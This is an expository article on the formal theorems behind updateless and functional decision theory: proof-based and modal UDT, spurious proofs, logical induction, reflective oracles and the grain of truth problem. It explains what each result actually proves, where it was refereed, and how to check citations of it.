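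Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If S proves only true statements, it can never prove that A will avoid an action, because A would respond to the proof by taking that action.

To show that A takes one box, he first observes that S can prove the right payoffs, $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, from U's code alone. He then rules out proofs of any other payoff. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing pays $42. One-boxing cannot pay two different amounts, so S would prove that A does not take one box. By step 1, A would take one box, and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it proves only the right payoffs. A compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

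Slepnev originally wrote that the extra proof would make S inconsistent, but changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. The current version of the post is therefore the better one to cite.

The post claims only that A is optimal relative to the formal system S, meaning that if S proves some action is best, A takes it. In the comments, one participant in the research thought the group had a good account of "fair" problems, where the proofs are easy, but none for even slightly unfair ones, such as a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs. A reader urged Slepnev to publish in a mainstream journal, and the participants discussed writing the result up with Dai as a co-author, but no journal article seems to have followed.

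### Spurious proofs

The first step of Slepnev's program prevents what researchers call spurious proofs, which are possible because "if P then Q" is true in classical logic whenever P is false. If an agent takes $5 when it could have taken $10, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, and a formal system may be able to prove it. An agent that finds this proof may take the $5 because of it, which makes the statement true. LessWrong's page on *ambient decision theory*, another name for proof-based UDT, lists a post by Slepnev with an example.

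Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, shows how this can happen. The world pays $5 for one action and $10 for the other, and the agent skips Slepnev's first step. For each action it tries possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it tries $5 first for the $5 action and $0 first for the $10 action. Let P be "the agent takes the $5". Peano arithmetic can then follow this reasoning:

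1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, and so it is provable that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0.
3. The agent tries $0 first for that action, so it records $0. It records $5 for the other action.
4. The agent therefore takes the $5, which makes P true.

So Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem it also proves P, and the agent mistakenly takes the $5 despite having the full source code and an oracle.

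Benson-Tilsen works out exactly which search orders lead to mistakes. With two actions, and ignoring ties, the agent chooses the worse one if the first payoff it tries for the better action is lower than both the worse action's true payoff and the first payoff it tries for the worse action. In the example, the agent first tries $0 for the $10 action, and both of the other payoffs are $5. If it had first tried $7 for the $10 action, it would have taken the $10.

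One theorem concerns an agent that knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs. Such an agent can guarantee the best result only by first searching, for every action, for a proof that it yields the highest possible payoff. If Peano arithmetic then proved that the agent would avoid some action, the agent would also find a proof that this action yields the maximum payoff, and would take it. This has the same effect as playing chicken. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the result as a technical report and limited the claim to "this class of simple agents".

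Benson-Tilsen later proved a broader result, which he said made the report obsolete. The new result covers agents that choose from a finite list of actions, learn about the world only by asking whether particular consequences are provable, and reach a decision for every possible pattern of answers. If such an agent does best in every world that simply assigns a payoff to each action, it must play chicken against each action and otherwise take the action with the highest provable payoff.

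The theorem compares only programs that work by checking what can be proved. It also excludes worlds with another agent that searches for proofs in the same way, where it may be impossible to prove what any action leads to. Someone could easily drop these limits and wrongly shorten the result to "UDT is the only optimal decision theory".

Benson-Tilsen complains that an agent that plays chicken seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and he doesn't know whether the agent would keep the rule if it could delete it. The rule is also hard to extend to an agent that reasons with probabilities, because it conditions on each action in turn, and conditioning on an action with probability zero is undefined.

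### Fallenstein's theorem

Slepnev also expressed his agent in provability logic, and a forum tutorial, *From halting oracles to modal logic*, explains how the two versions are connected. In January 2015 Benja Fallenstein used the logical version, modal UDT, to prove an optimality theorem in a post on MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.

A modal UDT agent has a finite list of actions and a finite list of outcomes, ranked from best to worst. It looks for proofs in PA+φ, which is Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom φ:

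1. Start with the best outcome. Go through the actions in order and take the first one for which PA+φ proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome".
2. If there is no such action, do the same for the next-best outcome, and so on down the list.
3. If no action provably leads to any outcome, take the first action.

This agent needs no separate rule about playing chicken, because it starts from the best outcome.

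In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the outcomes from best to worst are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. If the agent found a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, it would take that action and get the money, because the system proves only truths. But that outcome is impossible with a perfect predictor, so there is no such proof. The agent moves on to $1,000,000, finds a proof that one-boxing leads to it, and takes one box. Peano arithmetic is enough for this problem, without an extra axiom.

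Fallenstein calls a decision problem *provably extensional* if provability logic can prove that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. This is an exact version of the informal idea of a fair problem. The theorem says:

For every provably extensional decision problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get.

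It has these hypotheses:

- The actions and outcomes are finite in number, and formulas of provability logic can describe both the agent and the problem.
- The agent has an exact description of the problem and can tell whether any relevant statement is provable, however long the proof.
- Peano arithmetic is sound and φ is true.
- φ may be different for different problems.

To prove the theorem, let φ state the outcome of each action, which is fixed in a provably extensional problem. Let o* be the best of these outcomes and a* an action that leads to it. PA+φ proves "if I take a*, I get o*", so the search ends at this proof or earlier. If it ends earlier, the agent has proved that some other action leads to an outcome at least as good as o*, and takes that action. PA+φ proves only truths, so the agent gets that outcome. No outcome is better than o*, so the agent gets o* either way.

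An obvious objection is that φ gives the agent the answers. Fallenstein, in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, followed a reader's suggestion and proved a version that assumes less. In a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision theory that provability logic can describe, provided that modal UDT's formal system can prove which action the other theory chooses and what outcome it gets. The reason is similar. Modal UDT's search will reach the other theory's action and outcome unless it has already found a pair at least as good.

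A commenter on that post reported a further simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff. The agent needs only a strong enough axiom about the consistency of Peano arithmetic, not facts about the particular problem, because such an axiom settles every formula involved. This largely answers the complaint. The commenter called the necessary lemma an unpublished folk theorem and hoped to get it into a peer-reviewed source, but according to a later note, it is already in Boolos, who wrote a standard work on provability logic.

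### Problems that defeat modal UDT

No single φ works for every problem. The LessWrong contributor drnickbone had argued that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein turned the argument into a proof. For any theory T that provability logic can describe, there is a world that computes what T would do in that same world. It gives the second-best outcome to any agent that takes the same action as T, and the best outcome to any agent that takes a different one. The outcome depends only on the action, so the problem is provably extensional, yet T gets the second-best outcome and a simple alternative gets the best. Fiona's game against her copy, in the 2017 preprint, has the same structure.

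Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, some version of modal UDT is optimal, but also that no single version is optimal in all of them. Adding a suitable axiom to modal UDT lets it win the game built to defeat the old version, but the result is a different theory with an "evil" problem of its own. A writer who reverses the order of "every" and "some" when reporting the theorem states the claim that Fallenstein disproved.

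One reader thought these losses were harmless, because the agent that beats T has to reason longer than T, and T would do just as well if someone told it what that agent had decided. This is a reasonable defence of UDT as an ideal, but it replaces Fallenstein's standard of optimality with a weaker one.

Another example concerns predictors. Fallenstein's theorem covers worlds that run the agent, but not worlds where someone tries to prove what the agent will do. Herreshoff and a colleague found two worlds of the second kind:

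- In the first, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it takes action a.
- In the second, it gets the good outcome if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does not take a.

No modal decision theory wins in both worlds, though winning in either one alone is easy, since "always take a" wins in the first and "never take a" wins in the second. To win in both, it would have to take a in the first and avoid a in the second, and Peano arithmetic would have to prove that it does. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable, so if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable and the agent would do the same thing in both worlds. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, so if it also proved that the agent acts differently in the two worlds, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it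 cannot do that unless it is inconsistent.

Fallenstein's theorem covers Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs the agent's program, but not if the predictor reasons about the program without running it. The theorem has no probabilities, so it excludes a predictor who is right 99% of the time and the coin in counterfactual mugging. The agent chooses an action and has no observation to update on. Despite its name, the theorem therefore doesn't test the updateless part of UDT unless someone first rewrites policies as actions.

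The theorem also gives UDT no advantage over EDT. A follower of EDT who knew the outcome of every action and gave each action a nonzero probability would choose equally well. The theorem favours UDT over CDT in Newcomb's problem, but only if one judges a theory by what its followers receive.

### "Toward Idealized Decision Theory"

Soares and Fallenstein's paper began as MIRI technical report 2014–7 and appeared as a preprint in July 2015. Its first page describes it as an extended version of a paper accepted to AGI-2015, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. The shorter paper is almost certainly *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, which has the same authors and presents the same two attempts. Anyone who needs a refereed source should cite the conference paper, but its acceptance does not cover material that appears only in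 the longer version.

The first attempt uses a graph of causal and logical links but, like the 2017 preprint, gives no general method for drawing it. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent who takes the same action as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite action otherwise. The graph should show that the opponent's action depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness, but a method that looked only for exact copies of the agent would miss this.

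The second attempt uses the same proof search that Fallenstein used in the theorem, starting with the best outcome and working down. It does not need to locate copies of the agent, because a proof about the whole world accounts for them wherever they are. In retro blackmail, for example, Peano arithmetic proves that an agent who refuses is never blackmailed, so the agent refuses.

The paper does not claim that this algorithm is optimal, and describes two ways it can go wrong. One arises in a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so she writes 9 and trusts the agent to foresee it. The agent foresees it and writes 1, its best reply, so it gets $1 and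 the human gets $9.

The other failure comes from asking what another program should do. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", which yields 1, when "Medium" would yield 2 and "High" would yield 3. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", it gets 3. If the search tries "Medium" before "High", it recommends "Medium". The algorithm avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself, and Soares and Fallenstein cite Benson-Tilsen's report for this. But they ask whether it means anything to say what would happen if a program that always outputs "Low" chose "High", and they compare such a program to a rock with "Low" written on it.

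The paper concludes that UDT makes some progress on the problem of describing good decisions but doesn't fully solve it, and that a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles may not exist. Citing the paper as a proof that UDT is optimal is therefore a mistake.

### Hintze's thesis

The 2017 preprint's bibliography lists Daniel Hintze's "Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas" (2014) as a PhD dissertation at Arizona State University. Benson-Tilsen's reference list places it at Barrett, The Honors College, the university's undergraduate honours college, so it is very probably an undergraduate honours thesis. Anyone citing it should take the degree from the university's own record. The wiki page *Timeline of decision theory*, started by Issa Rice, dates it to 23 April 2014 and names MIRI as the publisher.

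According to the timeline, Hintze compares CDT, EDT, TDT and UDT 1.1 on Parfit's hitchhiker and the curious benefactor, a problem that may be the same as counterfactual mugging. A comparison on two problems can show that one theory sometimes beats another. Showing that a theory does at least as well throughout a class of problems requires defining the class and proving the claim for every problem in it. If the measure is expected utility before the problem begins, UDT 1.1 is by definition first or tied for first wherever outcomes depend only on the agent's policy, so ranking it first would add little. Ranking the other three theories would be more informative but would need its own proof.

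### Versions without an oracle, and later work

No refereed or machine-checked version of Fallenstein's theorem seems to exist. The proof is short, and anyone who knows provability logic can check it. Publishing the version for proofs of limited length would be more useful, because that version would apply to agents without an oracle. Fallenstein wrote in January 2015 that she, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had proved such a result but not yet published it.

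In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) examines when agents that can change themselves "tile", meaning that they preserve their properties, including their decision theory, over time. Earlier research on tiling used agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for them. Demski's agents maximise expected utility instead, and he sketches basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. Such a theorem can show that an agent has no reason to abandon UDT, but an agent could also be stable under a theory that performs badly.

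## Logical induction and reflective oracles: what the refereed theorems say

An agent that follows FDT or UDT has to reason from counterpossibles, and nobody has a general theory of how to do this. MIRI researchers have proved two groups of theorems that a reader could mistake for such a theory. The first group concerns logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The second concerns reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device. Refereed papers state results of both kinds, but none of them contains a general theory of reasoning from counterpossibles, and the agents in the first paper on reflective oracles follow CDT.

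### Prices for unproved sentences

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and an ideal Bayesian must be at least as sure of a statement as she is of anything that implies it, so she must be as certain that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not computed the digit would more sensibly give this a probability of 10%. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a standard of good reasoning that allows this kind of answer.

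They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and a probability of 10% means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 10 cents. Their set-up has four parts:

- A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a growing list of theorems of some theory, such as Peano arithmetic, day by day.
- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day.
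- A *trader* is a rule that fixes each day's orders to buy and sell. The orders must vary continuously with the day's prices.
- A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of her holdings rises without limit while her possible losses stay bounded. A value is possible if the theorems published so far don't rule it out.

A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose orders can be computed in polynomial time can exploit it. This weakens the older "Dutch book" test of rationality, in which a bookmaker finds a set of bets that someone with incoherent beliefs will accept and is certain to lose. A bookmaker who knows a theorem you don't can do this to you however sensible you are, so only a reasoner who knew all of mathematics would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient bookmaker can keep winning for ever.

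Their main theorem says that this is possible:

For every deductive process, there is a computable market that is a logical inductor over it.

Two of the many properties that follow from the criterion are especially important. First, every price converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. The second property is provability induction. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the market's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the deductive process won't publish a proof until much later. Otherwise a trader could buy the underpriced shares and wait for the proofs.

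Suppose that on each day n the market prices the sentence "the digit of π in position 10ⁿ is a 7" at 30 cents, before the digit has been computed. A trader sells one share, waits until the deductive process settles that digit, and then sells another. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, she collects 30 cents each time and pays out $1 one time in ten, so she makes an average of 20 cents a share. She never has more than 70 cents at risk on an unsettled bet, so she exploits the market. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences must therefore move towards 10 cents while the digits are unsettled, and each price moves to $0 or $1 once the deductive process has settled the digit.

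The "if" in this example is easy to overlook, but nobody has proved that one in ten of these digits is a 7, or that no efficient program can predict them. Garrabrant and colleagues attach a similar condition to their own example, in which the reasoner gives about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n. If the reasoner considers the nth digit on day n, the condition fails, because known programs compute that digit in time polynomial in n. By provability induction, a logical inductor would learn those digits instead of staying at 10%.

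The theorem also gives no guarantee about the 87,653rd digit on any particular day. The properties hold in the limit, and the preprint shows that a logical inductor remains one after any change to finitely many days' prices, so the first million days' prices could be nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it converges. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task, and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

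### Where the proofs are

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, in the proceedings of the 2017 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK). They define the criterion, state the existence theorem and describe the main properties, but warn that for lack of space the paper "does not include proofs of claims". They sketch the arguments for convergence and provability induction in a paragraph or so each. For everything else, including the construction of a logical inductor, they refer the reader to the 2016 preprint, which runs to more than 120 pages and has most of its proofs in appendices.

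The conference accepted the 2017 paper, which states the theorem, and the proof is in the 2016 preprint. Some of the referees may have read the preprint, but the acceptance doesn't show that they did, so it is a mistake to cite the 2017 paper as a refereed proof. A writer can cite that paper for a refereed statement of the theorem but has to cite the preprint for the proof. No journal version of the long preprint seems to exist.

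### Why these beliefs do not settle what would have happened

Logical induction supplies a formal definition of probabilities conditional on false logical sentences, which Yudkowsky and Soares lacked in 2017. On any day when the price of A is above zero, the probability of B given A is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A. The remaining question is whether an agent can trust that number when A describes an action her algorithm will never take.

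Suppose that an agent can take $5 or $10 and believes that if she took the $10 she would get nothing, so she takes the $5. A trader can bet on the payoff given that she takes the $10, but that bet is cancelled whenever she takes the $5, which she always does. The trader never profits, so the logical induction criterion doesn't force the market to correct the false belief. The price of "she takes the $10 and gets nothing" falls to zero, but so does the price of "she takes the $10", and the criterion doesn't fix the ratio between them. The agent can go on taking the $5, much like the agents in proof-based UDT that find spurious proofs.

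An obvious repair is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that every conditional bet sometimes pays out. She then learns what happens when she takes an action by chance, which may differ from what would happen if her program recommended it. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the agent's program but can't foresee her random choices. If the program normally takes both boxes, the predictor leaves box B empty, and on the rare occasions when she takes only box B, she gets nothing. She learns that one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Every price is accurate, but an agent whose program normally took one box would get $1,000,000.

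Garrabrant and colleagues write in the 2017 paper that it is "unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities", and they say in both papers that the algorithm does not make decisions. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, calls logical uncertainty a prerequisite for sound counterfactual reasoning. His example is two copies of an AI in a prisoner's dilemma, each of which needs a way to assign probabilities to both "my function outputs *cooperate*" and "my function outputs *defect*".

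Elsewhere in the same comments, Soares separates the prerequisite, a theory of logical uncertainty, from the problem of decision theory. He imagines a function that takes an AI's next action as input and returns how good the universe would then be. A theory of logical uncertainty would help find an input that makes the output large. A decision theory would have to specify which function is the right one, that is, what "if the AI takes that action" means. He reported that work on logical uncertainty had led to some new ideas about decision theory, all very early. Citing logical induction as the solution to logical counterfactuals therefore goes well beyond what its authors claim.

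In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as "an early attempt" to extend Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method of prediction, to mathematical uncertainty. They also point out that a set of beliefs has endless consequences, more than any agent can hold, so computable beliefs about logic always leave something out. This obstacle comes before any question about counterpossibles, because an agent may have no entirely correct hypothesis even about what her actual choice implies.

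Demski later tried a different approach with two academic computer scientists. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, TARK conference, 2023) builds decisions into the theory from the start. Roughly, its agent considers every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn high rewards, tests each one infinitely often, and follows those that lead to the rewards they promise. Because the agent judges hypotheses by the rewards it receives, it doesn't need to evaluate an output that its algorithm never gives. But it needs an endless series of decisions, and the theory gives little guidance on a choice that someone faces only once, such as MacAskill's Bomb.

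Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about the strategies such agents can converge to when they play against each other. Like Tennenholtz's folk theorem for programs that read each other's code, it describes which outcomes are possible and does not prove that the agents will cooperate.

### Matching pennies between two programs

Reflective oracles come from a different puzzle, about agents who try to predict one another. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wants the choices to match while the second wants them to differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the second predicts that the first will play heads, it plays tails. But if the first predicts that, it plays tails too. No pair of definite choices is consistent with both programs predicting correctly.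 The programs can't simulate each other, because the simulation would never end. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because it only answers questions about programs that don't consult an oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give the programs an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program can ask it whether a program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, and M may consult the same oracle. For programs that are sure to stop with an output of 0 or 1, an oracle is *reflective* if it obeys these rules:

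- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The last rule matters when a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered 0, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the rules permit a random answer.

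Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys the rules for every such program at once. They treat a complete set of answer probabilities as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, and map each point to the set of points that the rules would allow if the oracle answered the programs with the original point's probabilities. By a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the mapping sends some point to a set that contains that point, which is therefore a reflective oracle. The proof doesn't give a way to compute the oracle's answers.

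They then use the oracle to build an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and utilities between 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected utilities of the two actions. A small program tosses a coin that comes up 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with a probability above one half, and does what the oracle answers.

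In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Write p for the probability that the first player plays heads and q for the probability that the second does. The coin's probability is q for the first player and 1 − p for the second. If q were above one half, the first player would always play heads, so p would be 1. The second player's coin would then have probability 0, so the second player would always play tails and q would be 0, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if q is below one half. The only consistent values are p = q = 0.5, which is the game's one Nash equilibrium. The players randomise because the oracle's answers are random, although neither player's program contains a coin-tossing strategy.

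Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result that when several of these agents play a game, their probabilities of acting form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle obeys the rules for the questions they ask. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also corresponds to some reflective oracle. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle in effect determines which one the players reach. They can coordinate without talking because they all consult the same oracle, which real agents do not have.

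### Causal decision theorists with an oracle

The agents in this construction follow CDT, as Fallenstein and colleagues say in their abstract. An agent evaluates an action by considering what would happen if that action replaced the output of her own decision-making component while every other agent went on consulting the oracle as before. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, defecting earns her 1 more whatever the other player does. The oracle's output therefore leads her to defect, and leads an exact copy of her to do the same. Both get 0, whereas two followers of FDT would cooperate and get 2 each. Anyone who cites reflective oracles as support for FDT is citing agents that fail the twin prisoner's dilemma by FDT's standard.

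Fallenstein and colleagues also don't explain where an agent's counterfactuals come from. They assume that the agent already has a program that returns the consequences of each action, and require only that its output match the real world for the action the agent actually takes. A defender of FDT could substitute a program in which changing the agent's output also changes its copy's output, but she would have to write that program herself.

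The result has a refereed source, "Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Game Theory in Artificial Intelligence", which was accepted at the fifth workshop on Logic, Rationality, and Interaction (LORI), held in Taipei in October 2015. The longer preprint is titled "Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory" and is labeled an extended version. The two differ, so a writer would need to find a particular proof in the workshop paper before calling it refereed.

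### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who play the same game repeatedly. If each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called a "grain of truth", the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium. It is hard to find a large set of strategies for which this condition can hold. A player with beliefs about every strategy in the set will work out a best reply, and that reply must also be in the set, or the other players will have given it no probability.

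*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its example is a set of strategies that cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The set has one such strategy for each t, plus one that never defects first. A Bayesian who expects her opponent to use one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, and to defect afterwards. This best reply is also in the set. If the set is expanded to include tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it may no longer contain the best reply.

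Their own set contains every strategy that a program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. It includes all ordinary computable strategies and the best replies to a wide range of beliefs about the set. They also prove that one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell from the program how close the current guess is. Reflective oracles are weaker than the halting oracle in Slepnev's model of UDT, because their random answers give too little information to determine which programs halt.

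If the players don't know the rules of the game either, a Bayesian player may avoid a risky action forever and never learn that it was the best one. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acts for a while as though it were true. They prove that players who do this come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run. As in the 2015 paper, each agent treats the others as part of an environment that responds to its actions. The theorem does not use FDT or UDT, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma between Thompson samplers may end in permanent defection.

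The conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) refereed and accepted this paper in 2016. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers, so this is partly a self-correction. The earlier paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer had asked about ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. The new preprint gives a proof for that case and tidies many of the earlier proofs. It calls the 2016 paper its "conference version", but the 2016 review does not cover the proofs added since.

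Older sources lack the correction. Soares's 2016 comments list the grain of truth among the questions answered with MIRI's unusual tools. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states the solution as a corollary, but this is not independent confirmation because it is the same line of work by the same researcher. A writer who needs the result for known repeated games should cite the 2025 preprint and identify it as a preprint, unless a refereed version has since appeared.

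### The reviews that a funder commissioned

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which advises on and makes charitable grants, was deciding how much to give MIRI. It found MIRI's research hard to judge and arranged its own reviews. Open Philanthropy asked for work from the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff, partly because Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers and a co-author of the first paper on reflective oracles, had worked with MIRI on older projects. MIRI sent five pieces.

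| Work | Subject | Status at the time | External reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | A proof assistant that reasons about its own proofs | Refereed conference paper | 1 |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Approximate answers to hard computations | Unpublished draft | 2 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities for logical sentences | Preprint | 2 |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Learning when results arrive late | Preprint | 2 |
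| Logical induction | Probabilities for logical sentences | Not yet written up | None |

None of the five is about TDT, UDT or FDT, so it is a mistake to cite the exercise as a review of MIRI's decision theory. According to a MIRI reply in the forum thread *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, Open Philanthropy also left out the paper on the grain of truth, which MIRI had sent as the only one of its papers written with academic publication in mind. Logical induction had no external reviewers because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, wrote reviews of a presentation they had heard.

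Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains reviews of the two preprints and the refereed paper. The external reviewers, mostly professors of computer science, answered questions about novelty, clarity, the use of earlier work and whether the reasoning was defensible. They also had to estimate how long someone else would need to get similar results, and how much the results helped to explain good reasoning by agents with limited powers of deduction. The internal reviewers had to judge whether the work addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other approaches.

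The paper on the proof assistant did best. Its external reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" thought the theorems seemed correct but saw little use in them, because the algorithm takes double-exponential time and someone who had to stop it early couldn't tell how good the current probabilities were. Soares replied that the aim was to generalise ideal reasoning, not to find a practical algorithm, and that existing ideals were not even computable. His answer is fair but limited, and the reviewer's complaint about stopping early also applies to logical induction.

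A reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" found gaps in a lemma on which the main theorem depends. For instance, the proof treated a random quantity as though it were fixed. The reviewer concluded that the proof as written did not establish the result, but could probably be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications and updated the preprint. Another reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares agreed with nearly all of that review too. He thought that neither preprint was very interesting alone, and that they were valuable because attempts to combine them had led to logical induction.

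Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on the research and, tentatively, that the research had limited potential to reduce risks from AI. It compared everything reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still recommended a $500,000 grant, partly because of its own uncertainty and MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the risks.

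These reviews were in some ways more thorough than journal refereeing. Each of the four written works had at least three reviewers, whereas many mathematics journals ask for a single report, and Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda. But the reviewers were advising on a grant, so a paper could not pass or fail. A journal editor who received the report on "Asymptotic Convergence" would have held the paper back until the authors repaired the lemma and a referee checked it again, but here nobody had to approve the repair. Reviewers could also skip questions, and the one who doubted the usefulness of "Inductive Coherence" left the questions about technical quality blank. The reviews are good evidence of what a few experts thought of three papers, but they can't substitute for a journal's decision on any of them.

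In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy explains a new grant of $3,750,000 over three years largely by a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher outside MIRI, whom it does not name. It does not say whether the researcher had checked the proofs, and it adds that its advisers' views, taken together, still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research.

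## How to trace a cited result to a theorem

Open Philanthropy did not say whether its reviewer had checked the proofs behind logical induction, and most citations in this literature also leave it unclear whether anyone checked the proofs. A reader has to go back to the cited work to find out what it proves. The steps below are in the order that usually saves the most time, each with the error it catches.

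1. **Find the exact sentence that the citation relies on.** This catches wording that has grown stronger in copying, and claims that the cited author took from someone else.
2. **Open the work and find a numbered theorem, or establish that there is none.** This catches definitions, worked examples, simulations and informal arguments that people cite as proofs.
3. **List the hypotheses and the agents covered.** This catches dropped conditions, as when someone reports Fallenstein's theorem as though one version of modal UDT were best in every problem.
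4. **Compare versions.** This catches a quotation from a draft passed off as the final text, such as the firm claim about fair problems that Schwarz quoted from the draft he refereed.
5. **Confirm the venue on the venue's own page.** This catches preprints cited as refereed papers, refereed papers cited as preprints, and theses credited with the wrong degree, as Hintze's probably was.
6. **Look for errata, replies and machine-checked proofs.** This catches results that someone has since corrected, such as the 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem.
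7. **Rewrite the claim at the strength the source supports.** This catches whatever is left, which is often a single verb.

### From "informal case" to "demonstrate"

A machine-written topic page of April 2026 says studies "demonstrate" that FDT can outperform its rivals. It cites Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) and MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli's *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). Both papers exist and are about FDT, so someone who checked only that the references were real would find nothing wrong.

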